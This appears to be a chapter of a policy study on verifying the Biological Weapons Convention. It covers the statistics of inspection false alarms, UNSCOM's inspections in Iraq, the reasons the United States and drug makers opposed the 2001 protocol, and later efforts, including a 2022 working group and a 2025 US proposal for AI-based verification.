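Companies have their own reason to object to sampling. A drug maker may have spent years developing the strain it uses in production, and anyone who takes away a living sample can grow it or read its genes. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing on site for one suspected agent and leaving the sample behind, but the test would not detect other microbes.

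### False alarms

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 5,000 sites work lawfully and one secretly makes weapons. Inspectors apply a check to every site that catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of lawful sites. They will flag about 100 lawful sites and have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the guilty one, so a flagged site has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the violator. Visiting each of those 100 lawful sites once would use up most of the 120 visits a year that the composite text allowed worldwide.

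Inspectors can do much better by combining checks that go wrong for different reasons. For instance, they might compare a company's purchases with its sales and separately interview its staff. The table assumes that every check is as accurate as the first, that the checks are independent, and that inspectors act only on sites that fail all of them.

| Checks failed | Lawful sites flagged, on average | Chance of flagging the violator | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
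|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 80% | 0.8% |
| Two | 2 | 64% | 24% |
| Three | 0.04 | 51% | 93% |

If a site has to fail all three checks before anybody acts, a flagged site is very probably guilty, but a violator now has almost an even chance of escaping.

The improvement also depends heavily on the two checks being independent. A maker of cattle vaccine might fail both a test for anthrax and a review of its purchases for the same innocent reason. If half of the lawful sites that failed the first check also failed the second, inspectors would still have about 50 false alarms, and a site that failed both would have only a 1 per cent chance of being guilty.

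Intelligence helps by shortening the list of suspects. If a reliable tip places the violator among 20 sites, checking each one once will flag, on average, fewer than one compliant site, and a flagged site will be the violator about two-thirds of the time. This works because a violation is much more likely at each of these sites, even though the check is no more accurate.

Zakaria and Naik reach a similar position without the arithmetic. They think it is impossible to verify all biological research and would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a graded judgement of each country. That judgement would draw on several sources, including the country's voluntary reports under the convention and its health reporting to the World Health Organization.

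### Practice visits and *House of Cards*

Real inspectors do not know their error rates, unlike the inspectors in the example. The practice visits of the 1990s gave some evidence about one of these rates, how often inspectors wrongly suspect lawful sites. Pearson describes three visits that governments reported to the Ad Hoc Group in July 1996.

Canada held a trial visit at a defence research establishment, where the visitors found that cross-checking data sets was the best way to clear up apparent discrepancies. Britain and Brazil together held another at the Instituto Butantan, a biomedical institute in São Paulo, using the on-site methods that VEREX had studied. In a short time, their team gained a much better understanding of the work there, and it reported no harm to commercial interests. The two governments also thought such a visit gave the host a chance to correct mistakes in its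 declaration.

Australia tested a routine inspection at a biotechnology company to learn whether such inspections could confirm a declaration, whether they might deter cheating, and how much they would disrupt the business. The inspectors examined a random selection of production records under managed access. They concluded that inspections need not interrupt production or expose secrets, and that inspections would "significantly deter violations" because of the risk of discovery.

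The conclusion about deterrence went further than the evidence, since the company was lawful. Measuring how often inspectors would miss a violation would require hiding signs of forbidden work at a test site and sending in a team that did not know what to look for. The European Union was more cautious in a paper published the same month. It thought visitors were unlikely to find concrete evidence of weapons work, but hoped they might hear employees contradict one another, and it wanted hosts to have only about 24 hours' notice.

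Mathews (2000) recalled that governments ran many trial inspections in their chemical industries while developing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and called these very useful. Biology lacked comparable preparation, which was the main complaint in the Stimson Center's *House of Cards*. The report came out in May 2001, two months before the United States rejected the composite text. The center had asked 35 specialists how they would monitor the Biological Weapons Convention. They met in four groups, made up of academic researchers, scientists from drug and biotechnology companies, defence contractors and former inspectors. *House of Cards* compared the groups' ideas with the draft protocol.

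According to Smithson, who directed the center's work on chemical and biological weapons, the specialists thought the draft contained most of the right tools, including interviews, document reviews and sampling. The industry and academic groups proposed something close to managed access. But the specialists wanted far more than the four visitors and two days the draft allowed. Steven Projan, who directed antibacterial research at the drug company Wyeth-Ayerst, said that such a team "couldn't even get through to all of the bathrooms at my facility". All the specialists agreed that inspections must distinguish innocent sites from guilty ones, since a weak inspection would leave both under suspicion.

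The specialists believed that inspectors could achieve this under better terms. That was an informed opinion, so they asked for field trials to test it. In *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol*, a summary of the study, the Stimson Center cautioned that a protocol based on unproven techniques could weaken the ban. The US Congress had already passed a law requiring trials, but Smithson told senators in February 2002 that American industry had still not held any. A later group of more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers drew up detailed plans for trials, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in 2004.

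### The inspections in Iraq

The best real test of biological inspections took place in Iraq, which had something to hide. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, in April 1991 to find and eliminate the country's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had no right to refuse an inspection, and it badly wanted the UN to lift its sanctions and oil embargo. UNSCOM could arrive without notice, interview staff, read records, tag equipment, install cameras and fly over sites. It sent more than 70 biological missions, most of them to several sites. One team of almost 100 people spent all day at the headquarters of the Iraqi air force.

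Iraq at first denied having had any offensive biological programme. In April 1995 the United Nations (1995) published UNSCOM's reasons for not believing this. The strongest concerned Iraq's imports of growth media. Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988, supposedly for hospital tests, although by its own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. It had bought almost 200 years' supply of a product that the manufacturer guaranteed for four or five years.

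Other details made the hospital story less plausible. Hospitals normally receive growth media in packages of a kilogram or less, because the product spoils quickly after opening, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. They also did not include the types that hospitals used most. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry went on buying small packages through its own import office. About 17 tons were missing. Iraq said it had sent this material to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the media and the records after the war. Officials produced documents to support part of this account, then admitted that they had "recreated" them.

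UNSCOM also doubted Iraq's claim that it had built a large plant called Al Hakam to make animal feed. The design included costly air filters of the kind laboratories use to contain infectious germs. No foreign contractor had visited, and Iraq had falsified paperwork for a fermenter by naming a different site as its destination. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of one building, officials said they had lost that page.

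The inspectors found inconsistencies by comparing purchases, packaging, building plans and official explanations, without needing a sample of anthrax. According to a *New York Times* account relayed by the news agency JTA, UNSCOM also asked a handful of governments in December 1994 about sales to Iraq, and Israel supplied documents on ten tons of growth media from a British company.

On 1 July 1995, more than four years after the inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of Iraq's secret weapons programmes for much of their history, left Baghdad and received asylum in Jordan. The government, presumably worried about what Kamel would reveal, said he had been hiding information and invited UNSCOM's chairman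 back. On 17 August it admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later an Iraqi general directed the chairman to a farm that had supposedly belonged to Kamel. Boxes in a locked chicken house there held more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about nuclear work.

The inspectors had therefore forced Iraq to admit making biological agents before Kamel defected. Iraq admitted to the bombs and warheads only after he left, and the inspectors might have waited much longer if he had stayed. The chairman met Kamel only after these disclosures, on the way home through Jordan, so Iraq's fear of what Kamel knew seems to have mattered more at first than anything he told the UN.

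### Can inspection work?

Sceptics can find support in this history. Ward writes that when the United States blocked negotiations on a protocol in 1991, it argued that verifying the convention was extremely difficult at best and beyond the ability of any international body. Iraq then deceived international inspectors for four years, although they had far greater powers than any treaty was likely to give them. UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, concedes in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the right to go anywhere at any time came from the end of a war and is unlikely to serve as a model.

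Yang draws the opposite lesson, that experienced inspectors can tell whether a plant is being used as declared. Yang's own team found nothing seriously wrong in 1998, so the evidence comes mainly from the earlier missions. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, published before the American-led invasion of 2003, states that Iraq's declarations had become more accurate only because of sanctions, military force and vigorous inspections supported by information from other countries.

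The more hopeful reading fits the evidence better, as long as it includes those conditions. Through persistence, wide access and foreign sales records, the inspectors exposed a large programme that Iraq was determined to hide. A team of four with two days and no right to take samples would probably have failed. Iraq is a single case, and its purchasing agents left an unusually clear trail. A government that bought growth media in small lots, or made its own, would have been harder to catch.

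The inspectors had no way to confirm that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, though it probably had. Iraq said it had destroyed them in 1991, but the UN had not supervised the work, and Iraq had lied about so much else that UNSCOM could not take its word. In January 1999 UNSCOM told the United Nations Security Council that it could not draw up a balance of what Iraq had made and what it had destroyed, because it had no firm figure for either. The CIA still assessed that Iraq had biological seed stock and thousands of munitions suitable for chemical or biological agents. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It found some undeclared laboratories of unclear purpose, controlled by the security services, but no biological weapons and no evidence of significant production after 1991, according to openDemocracy.

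## Why did the United States and the drug industry oppose the protocol, and did they alone sink it?

The United States said it rejected the composite text mainly because biological activities are hard to check. On 25 July 2001 its negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the draft would not improve his government's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter states that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would endanger American biodefence work and confidential business information, and that no amendment could fix it. The State Department's International Information Programs office published the full speech in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

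Pearson and colleagues answered the speech almost line by line in August and called the rejection a huge mistake. They were not neutral. Graham Pearson had run Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down and had been a British expert on VEREX. Dando and Whitby recall that the team had been supplying the Geneva delegates with papers since 1997. Many of their replies are still convincing, though some answer a different point from the one Mahley made.

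### Would the protocol have produced useful information?

Mahley assumed that a protocol should help to uncover secret weapons work. He said American officials had considered even the most intrusive inspections physically possible and had concluded that these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. They also doubted that anyone could keep a proper list of sites, because thousands or even tens of thousands of facilities in the United States alone might be relevant to the convention, and their number and locations kept changing.

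At a press conference the same day, reproduced in International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001), Mahley said the negotiations had never been about a verification protocol, because the United States knew of no way to verify the convention under the US definition of verification. This was inconsistent with his statement in 1994 to the special conference that created the Ad Hoc Group, when he said that declarations and visits to facilities would provide "a solid foundation for the verification regime".

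Pearson and colleagues thought Mahley should have compared the protocol with what governments had without it, which was only press reports, intelligence estimates and patchy voluntary reports. The protocol would have added compulsory declarations and ways to follow them up. Information from inspections is incomplete under any treaty, and the drafters had not meant to list every relevant site. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. The United States had itself pressed successfully to reduce the number of defence and production sites that would have to be declared.

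This was the right comparison for a government deciding whether to join. Mahley wanted information that could support a judgement about compliance, but information that falls short of that can still help an intelligence service decide where to look. Pearson and colleagues were less persuasive when they objected that the group's mandate did not mention uncovering illicit activity. They rated random visits as a good deterrent, but visits can deter illicit activity only if they might reveal it.

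### Was the chemical treaty a misleading model?

Many Western delegations had modelled the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Mahley thought was a serious error. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and for economic reasons only a limited number of plants do so. Governments could declare these plants, inspectors could visit them regularly, and finding an undeclared one would itself raise questions. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. Governments would declare what he called an almost random selection of these facilities, and visitors would see a random sample of that selection. Most visits would also be to the countries least likely to cheat.

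Pearson and colleagues replied that Mahley had exaggerated how complete the chemical system was, since laboratories that made less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals did not have to be declared. Pearson and colleagues also compared inspection rates. If states declared 2,500 biological facilities worldwide, the maximum of 90 random visits a year would cover 3.6 per cent of them. In 2000 the chemical inspectorate planned to inspect 8 per cent of the plants making one class of dual-use chemicals, and only 0.1 per cent of the much larger group of general organic chemical plants.

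These figures show that a treaty can work with thin coverage, but they do not refute Mahley's point about undeclared sites. Supporters of the protocol expected a government that cheated outside its declared plants to lose its cover story. That reasoning works well if nearly every suitable plant is declared. Under the composite text, however, thousands of lawful biological facilities would have gone undeclared, and a government could have hidden weapons work in one of them.

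Pearson and colleagues replied to the complaint about geography that no treaty open to all countries could single out suspects, and that routine inspections affected fewer than 40 per cent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members. They were right, but their reply amounts to a concession that most visits would have gone to innocent places. Mahley's complaint was still overstated, because every state with declared sites, including those Washington suspected, would have received some random visits.

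### Biodefence secrets

The United States had described the largest biodefence programme of any participant, so it thought it had the most to lose. Mahley said the draft's declarations did not protect sensitive defence work well enough, while its exemptions would let a cheat hide large projects at sites nobody had to declare. Closing the exemptions, he argued, would make the risk to American secrets unbearable.

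According to Pearson and colleagues, the United States had created much of this problem itself by insisting that states declare only their larger defence sites in detail. Other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted the draft, which did not require anyone to reveal weaknesses in their defences. One article also protected every member's right to do defensive research, but it did not address Mahley's worry, which was about keeping that research secret. The reply about the exemptions is stronger, because a government cannot fairly reject a treaty for a loophole it demanded.

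Pearson and colleagues also wrote that the United States was already more open about its biodefence work than any other country. That claim looked weaker on 4 September 2001, when the *New York Times* reported on several secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and it planned to engineer a more potent strain of anthrax, like one that Russian scientists had made, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials described all of this as defensive. According to the newspaper, they also said that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the draft.

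The projects help explain Mahley's concern, but they also make it harder to sympathise with. The composite text would have required the United States to summarise its whole biodefence programme every year in a legally binding declaration, so officials would have had to either mention this work or leave it out. The bomb was also legally doubtful, because the convention bans weapons and means of delivery and makes no explicit exception for defensive tests. If American intelligence had found similar projects in Iran, Washington would very probably have treated them as evidence of a violation.

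### Business secrets and false suspicion

Mahley said that random visits could harm innocent companies even though they had almost no chance of finding anything at a guilty one. A cheat can clean up before visitors arrive. Visitors to an honest plant could still see the size of its tanks, which reveals how large a market the company expects, and the arrangement of its equipment, which may be what makes the plant efficient. To protect such details, the company would have to restrict the visitors often, and it still could not be sure what they had inferred. The restrictions might also look like signs of guilt. If a rival or a hostile government made an unfounded accusation, refuting it would burden the company and would probably come too late to prevent the damage.

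Pearson and colleagues noted that hosts of the practice visits had found little risk to secrets. The United States would also have received at most seven random visits a year, whereas its own Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made about 22,000 inspections. Drug companies that worked with toxins already came under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose routine inspections were more intrusive than the proposed visits. Their best evidence was Mahley's own statement to a congressional subcommittee in September 2000 that the United States had so far lost no sensitive military or commercial information through chemical inspections. He was confident that the government could protect biological sites equally well by the time a protocol took effect.

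The FDA comparison shows that the visits would have been a small burden, but it is little help on secrecy, since FDA inspectors work for the company's own government. The visitors would have worked for the new organisation and not for any government, although Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told CNN that the draft would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors "start poking around American pharmaceutical companies". Pearson and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because the hosts controlled what the visitors saw, and the visitors could hardly have learned much of value.

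They dismissed the risk of false suspicion too quickly. They wrote that American officials had given the same warning about chemical inspections and that it had not come true. But chemical inspectors had been at work for only four years, and a short visit without samples could have done little to clear an accused biological plant.

### What the drug companies would accept

According to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett, 1998), the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represented companies that developed over 90 per cent of the new medicines used around the world. Gillian Woollett, who worked for PhRMA, named three main worries: losing confidential information, unwarranted damage to companies' reputations, and expensive new regulations. PhRMA acknowledged that its members' technology could also make weapons, so it insisted on due process and a presumption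 of innocence and offered the negotiators technical help.

The association supported some kinds of checks. In August 2000 several of its representatives wrote a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that favoured a strong protocol. The paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, reported that both organisations supported yearly declarations, investigations of suspected violations and managed access. They disagreed about visits to sites that nobody suspected. The FAS considered these essential, while the industry thought they were not worth the risk to secrets and reputations.

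Both organisations also wanted American law to let an inspected site's managers, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see, because the managers would know which information was confidential and how else to answer inspectors' questions. Company owners would have to approve any declaration about their plants before the government submitted it, and could comment on proposed inspectors. Klotz and colleagues argued that these rules would fit the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

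*Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) reports that PhRMA wanted three-quarters of the governing council to vote in favour before an investigation could begin. With all 51 members voting, an accuser would have needed 39 votes, compared with 26 under the composite text. The industry assumed that nobody would ever find probable cause against a legitimate company, so a strict rule would not harm its members. But the rule might have done serious harm if a government had hidden a weapons programme inside a company.

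The composite text gave the industry much of what it wanted, including a temporary exemption from random visits for many drug plants. PhRMA's published objections were also narrower than the US government's. It objected to one of the protocol's three main parts and accepted the other two with conditions, whereas Mahley rejected the whole structure.

At his press conference, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. The documents are mostly consistent with this, though they cannot show what happened in private. According to Tucker, the Clinton administration's departments of defense, energy and commerce wanted a less intrusive system, partly to protect military secrets, while the staff of the National Security Council wanted a stronger one. PhRMA shared the departments' view, and in September 1997 its representatives met the council's staff to demand a government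 position that would protect the industry. The companies seem to have strengthened a side that already had powerful members.

### Why chemical companies had agreed to inspections

American chemical companies had faced much the same problem a few years earlier and cooperated. They helped develop the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the biological negotiators later copied almost word for word, according to Klotz and colleagues. CSIS called the chemical industry a valuable partner in designing that treaty's monitoring and held it up as a model for drug companies. The chemical companies accepted routine inspections of up to 96 hours at some plants.

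Drug companies could fairly say they had more to lose. In 1999 Congress noted that a single strain of bacteria might represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. However, this is an argument against sampling, which was not allowed on random visits. Investigations could have involved sampling, but PhRMA was willing to accept them.

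Preparation and incentives probably explain more of the difference. Chemical companies had experience with trial inspections, which American drug companies lacked. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so exporters had a commercial reason to want their government to join. Dando and Whitby note that Tucker had urged the biological negotiators to copy this combination of rewards for members and penalties for outsiders. But the draft protocol offered American drug companies very little in return for the burden of complying.

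The United States accepted chemical inspections reluctantly. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention only after the administration had agreed to 28 conditions, some of which weakened the treaty, according to Pearson and colleagues. Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the Senate would probably not approve the composite text because it violated requirements his delegation had explained many times, though he did not list them in the speech. Pearson and colleagues replied that the administration had made little effort to involve Congress during the talks, which made the prediction partly self-fulfilling.

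### The fight over export controls

Developing countries were dissatisfied with the draft for their own reasons. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign against the export restrictions that Western governments coordinated through the Australia Group. According to Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, these countries proposed that a government would have to approve a sale of biological equipment whenever the buyer's government promised to use it peacefully. A panel of experts could overrule a refusal by majority vote. Members would also have to abolish the Australia Group.

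Suppose a government had refused to sell a fermenter because an informant in the buyer's country had reported a weapons programme there. To justify the refusal, the government would have had to show the panel that the buyer was breaking the convention. It could have revealed what the informant had said, which might have exposed the informant, or stayed silent and probably lost.

The developing countries had a legal argument in Article X, but some of their proposals would have damaged the protocol's main purpose. In 1999 the non-aligned states suggested that if enough countries asked for visits to help them with matters such as laboratory safety, the secretariat should make fewer random visits that year, or none.

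Mahley cited this dispute as another reason to reject the draft. He said that a delegation had demanded that very week that all parallel export control arrangements end once the protocol took effect. Pearson and colleagues answered that the composite text contained no such demand and, if anything, favoured stronger export laws. They were right about the text, but some delegations had not accepted it, as Mahley pointed out, and the group's rules required every delegation to agree.

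### Would other countries have blocked it anyway?

Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, and traces the problem to the 1994 mandate. Western states wanted measures to promote compliance. In exchange, they accepted Russia's demand to discuss definitions and the developing countries' demand to discuss Article X. Since the group worked by consensus, each side could hold up the parts it disliked until it got what it wanted.

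Russia used its part of the mandate to propose definitions of more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention only because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted investigations to require approval from the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. It later proposed excluding evidence from defectors, who had been the main source of information about the Soviet programme. Ward suspected that Russia was protecting ongoing illegal work, and the proposals are consistent with that suspicion but do not prove it.

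Ward's best evidence comes from the weeks after Tóth issued the composite text. Russia insisted on its definitions and joined China in demanding that the group remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. Iran said there would be no protocol until the dispute over exports was settled. Ward concludes that the talks had reached an impasse by 4 May, when several of these states called for a return to the rolling text.

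The mood seemed very different by late July, when nearly all the participating states backed the composite text as the basis for a final decision. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, quote an official close to the talks as saying that the United States was the only country not to support the protocol at that session. But a government could accept the text as the basis for a decision and still demand changes, and the remark about export controls that Mahley quoted suggests that at least one government meant to.

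Ward shows that agreement was far from certain, but his claim that failure was inevitable goes beyond his evidence, and some of that evidence counts against it. In the negotiations on chemical weapons and on nuclear testing, China and some non-aligned states made similar attacks on a chairman's compromise text, and negotiators reached agreement after those states won further concessions. Ward thinks the discontent in 2001 was much wider, which may be true. But Russia, China and Iran never had to decide whether to block a draft that nearly everyone else supported, because the United States rejected it first.

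The United States had also helped to weaken the draft that it later criticised as too weak. In his speech, Mahley criticised attempts to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks, but Pearson and colleagues point out that five months earlier his delegation had proposed letting a host refuse to provide samples during such an investigation.

Their argument is weaker when they dispute Mahley's claim that American objections were old. They counted only 16 American working papers among more than 450, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and thought a dissatisfied government would have written more. Tucker offers a better explanation for the low count. The American agencies could not agree on a position for the first three years, so the delegation lacked the instructions it needed to write substantial papers. Tucker also reported in early 1998 that the United States opposed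 random visits, which supports Mahley.

The other governments could have tried to go ahead, since the protocol could have taken effect without the United States. Pearson and colleagues urged them to take the text to the UN General Assembly, expecting that ratification would take at least four years and leave time to persuade Washington. Most governments chose not to continue. Their reluctance is understandable, because a protocol without the United States would have lacked the country with the largest known biodefence programme and much of the world's drug industry.

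### How the negotiations ended

The last session closed on 17 August 2001 without even a report on the group's work. According to Whitehair and Brugger, the delegates agreed on most of the report but could not agree whether to blame the United States, even indirectly.

Soon afterwards, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. On 1 November President George W. Bush proposed several ways to strengthen the convention, including national criminal laws, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and a code of ethics for scientists. The convention's fifth review conference opened in Geneva on 19 November. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told delegates that the protocol would have given cheats a "safe harbor" and everyone else a false sense of security. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review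 Conference*, replied that a cheat would probably not join a protocol that made exposure more likely. That is doubtful, because the Soviet Union joined the convention itself while expanding its weapons programme.

Bolton also named countries that the United States believed were violating the convention. A reporter asked repeatedly whether Washington would use the treaty's complaint procedures against them, as Cuba had done against the United States in 1997, and got no answer.

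On 7 December, the day the conference was due to end, the United States proposed to terminate the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and hold annual meetings instead. No other country supported ending the mandate. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* quotes a European official who said the proposal came "out of the blue". American diplomats had not mentioned it even at a meeting of Western countries earlier that day, though Bolton said the United States had been hinting at it for weeks. In the uproar, the delegates suspended the conference for almost a year.

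A State Department official told Brugger instead that the conference was already in trouble because Iran and others objected to American language about violations, and some non-aligned states again wanted a way to overturn refusals to sell biotechnology. According to the official, the Europeans and the non-aligned states used the American proposal as an excuse. The disputes were real, and they support Ward's view that the conflict over exports had not gone away. But the delegates had largely agreed on many other measures, several of them American ideas, and a surprise proposal on the last afternoon was a poor way to rescue an agreement.

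American opposition hardened over the following year. Meier reports in *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* that in September 2002 Bolton told allies the United States wanted no meetings of the convention's members before 2006. He also said he would again name countries he accused of cheating unless the resumed conference was very short. Western governments concluded that they should accept whatever they could get.

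The conference resumed in November 2002 and finished in four days instead of the planned two weeks, with less than two hours of open debate. Tóth, who was presiding, offered a one-page decision that delegates could take or leave. India, Iran, Pakistan, Mexico and Cuba objected at first but gave way. Members would meet once a year from 2003 to 2005 to discuss national laws and the security of pathogens, then disease surveillance and the response to alleged attacks, and finally codes of conduct for scientists. Any conclusions would need consensus. The agenda left out compliance and any new legal agreement. For the first time, a review conference produced no final declaration. The decision did not mention the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which therefore remained legally in force, but the group had not met again when Ward wrote in 2004.

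### Technical and political causes

Governments that agreed biology was technically hard to verify still reached opposite conclusions about the protocol, so the technical problems alone do not explain its rejection. According to Ward, the Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about whether anyone could verify the convention, but decided that greater openness could still deter violations. Mahley said the Europeans saw many faults in the draft but thought it would do more good than harm. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators on the original convention, told Congress in July 2001 that completing the protocol would enhance American security despite its clear imperfections (Mahley 2001, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

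Nobody can be sure what a different president would have done. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the text too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's White House, wrote that the administration would have embraced it. Harris had worked more closely on the subject, but the agencies that opposed random visits under Clinton would still have been part of the government.

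In reflections from 2010 that Dando and Whitby quote, Mahley wrote that a protocol "was never a priority objective" for senior American political leaders. He said officials examined other countries' proposals and found good reasons why they would not work, but nobody told them to develop alternatives that might. This makes the claim that no amendment could have saved the draft less persuasive, because the government had put far less effort into repairing the draft's faults than into finding them.

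Still, the technical problems made the protocol easy to give up. Its defenders could promise only that it would make cheating riskier, and they could not say by how much. Because this benefit was uncertain, modest risks to companies and defence laboratories counted heavily. If visitors could have confidently told a weapons plant from a vaccine plant, American officials would have found it harder to reject the protocol, and drug companies would have had less reason to fear false suspicion. Better inspection methods would have done much less to settle the argument over exports, because Iran and its allies wanted easier access to equipment and Western governments wanted to keep the right to refuse it.

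## Can verification be added to a ban that began without it?

Efforts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention have not yet succeeded. In December 2026, its members were trying to finish a report whose main recommendation on verification was to set up another group to work on the issue. Under the draft timetable, that group would report to a review conference expected in 2032, 57 years after the convention took effect. Governments have strengthened the checks in other arms control agreements in much less time.

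### Twenty years without negotiations

The annual meetings that began in 2003 continued, with changes of topic, until 2020. Governments could use them to compare their laws and discuss disease surveillance, but had no mandate to negotiate. A mandate required the consent of every member, and the United States withheld its consent under presidents of both parties. In December 2009 the Obama administration announced that it would not try to revive talks on a verification protocol. Iran and other non-aligned states wanted those talks and had little interest in smaller steps. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of meetings and left the task to the members' annual meeting in 2017.

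Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the convention's meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that the consensus rule also ended the Ad Hoc Group. Several delegations wanted to keep working after the United States rejected the composite text, and without the rule they could have. A majority vote would not have bound the United States, but it would have kept the negotiations going for a later administration to join.

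A government can also use the rule to stop discussion without opposing verification openly. After 2022, Russia objected to the terms on which observers could take part in the annual meetings, so the members could not adopt rules of procedure. Without those rules, they could not discuss anything of substance. According to CBW Events, they were left to take only the formal decisions needed to hold the next year's meetings.

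### The working group of 2022

Few people expected much from the ninth review conference, which met at the end of 2022, a few months after Russia had accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. But the United States had softened its position a little in late 2021, when it proposed a group of experts to look at ways of increasing confidence in compliance. The conference agreed by consensus to create a working group open to all members. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later told delegates that this had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

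The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reprints the group's mandate, which was to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". Compliance and verification was one of seven subjects. The others included scientific developments, the voluntary annual reports and cooperation under Article X. The conference also asked the group to recommend how to set up two permanent bodies, one to review science and one to support cooperation. It gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish by the end of 2025.

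Governments could officially discuss verification for the first time since 2001. But the group could only make recommendations, and only by consensus. The word "possible" in the mandate was a deliberate compromise that committed nobody to a binding agreement.

### What different governments want

Russia and many non-aligned states have long called for a binding protocol, usually modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires declarations and inspections. At the working group's February 2026 meeting, some delegations argued that no effective verification system had ever been voluntary, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The convention's own record with voluntary reports supports them, since a government with something to hide can choose not to send one.

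Supporters of a binding system disagree about what it should check. Some want it to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which would include the promise in Article X to share technology. The United States proposed limiting it to Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which required members to destroy their stocks. Other delegations pointed out that more articles contain prohibitions, such as the one on helping anyone else acquire the weapons. That objection is reasonable, and those prohibitions would be easy to include. Article X is harder because inspectors would have to judge whether a rich country had shared enough equipment and knowledge, which would bring the old quarrel over export controls into the verification system.

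Another camp would combine a binding core with voluntary measures. Members could start with whatever they could agree on, and willing governments could try out methods before anyone had to accept them. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft encouraged members to test verification measures in practice with their industries and report the results. Such tests could supply the field trials that the Stimson Center's specialists asked for in 2001.

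The proposal with the widest support is a scientific advisory body. It would have a large review group and a smaller committee of up to 25 experts, with temporary groups for particular questions. The body could tell governments, for example, whether portable DNA sequencers had made sampling more informative, but it could not carry out inspections.

Even so, delegates have spent days on how the scientific advisory body should work. Some wanted the experts to report by consensus, though many of them would accept a report that set out the disagreements. Others worried that if only a review conference could create a temporary group, an urgent scientific question might have to wait five years. The advisory body is also politically tied to the body for cooperation. Some delegations insist that the two have equal prominence, and at one session the negotiators reordered paragraphs to make the two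 texts mirror each other. An argument about who may donate to a cooperation fund can therefore delay scientific advice.

Peer review and voluntary visits need no agreement. France proposed peer review in 2011 and held a trial in 2013, when it invited foreign experts to examine how it carried out the convention. In 2018 Georgia opened a laboratory to foreign experts after Russia had accused the United States of doing weapons work there, but Russia kept making the accusation. Such visits can reassure governments that are willing to believe the host, but they do little about a government suspected of cheating, because it does not have to invite anyone. The October draft proposed an online platform for sharing the lessons of voluntary visits but acknowledged that the visits were no substitute for verification.

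### The American proposal for an AI system

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the COVID pandemic on reckless experiments and called on every country to stop developing biological weapons. NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reported that he planned to meet other leaders about the project.

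Specialists were surprised, because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and said his remarks "contained little substance". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Fluegel urged the convention's members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening.

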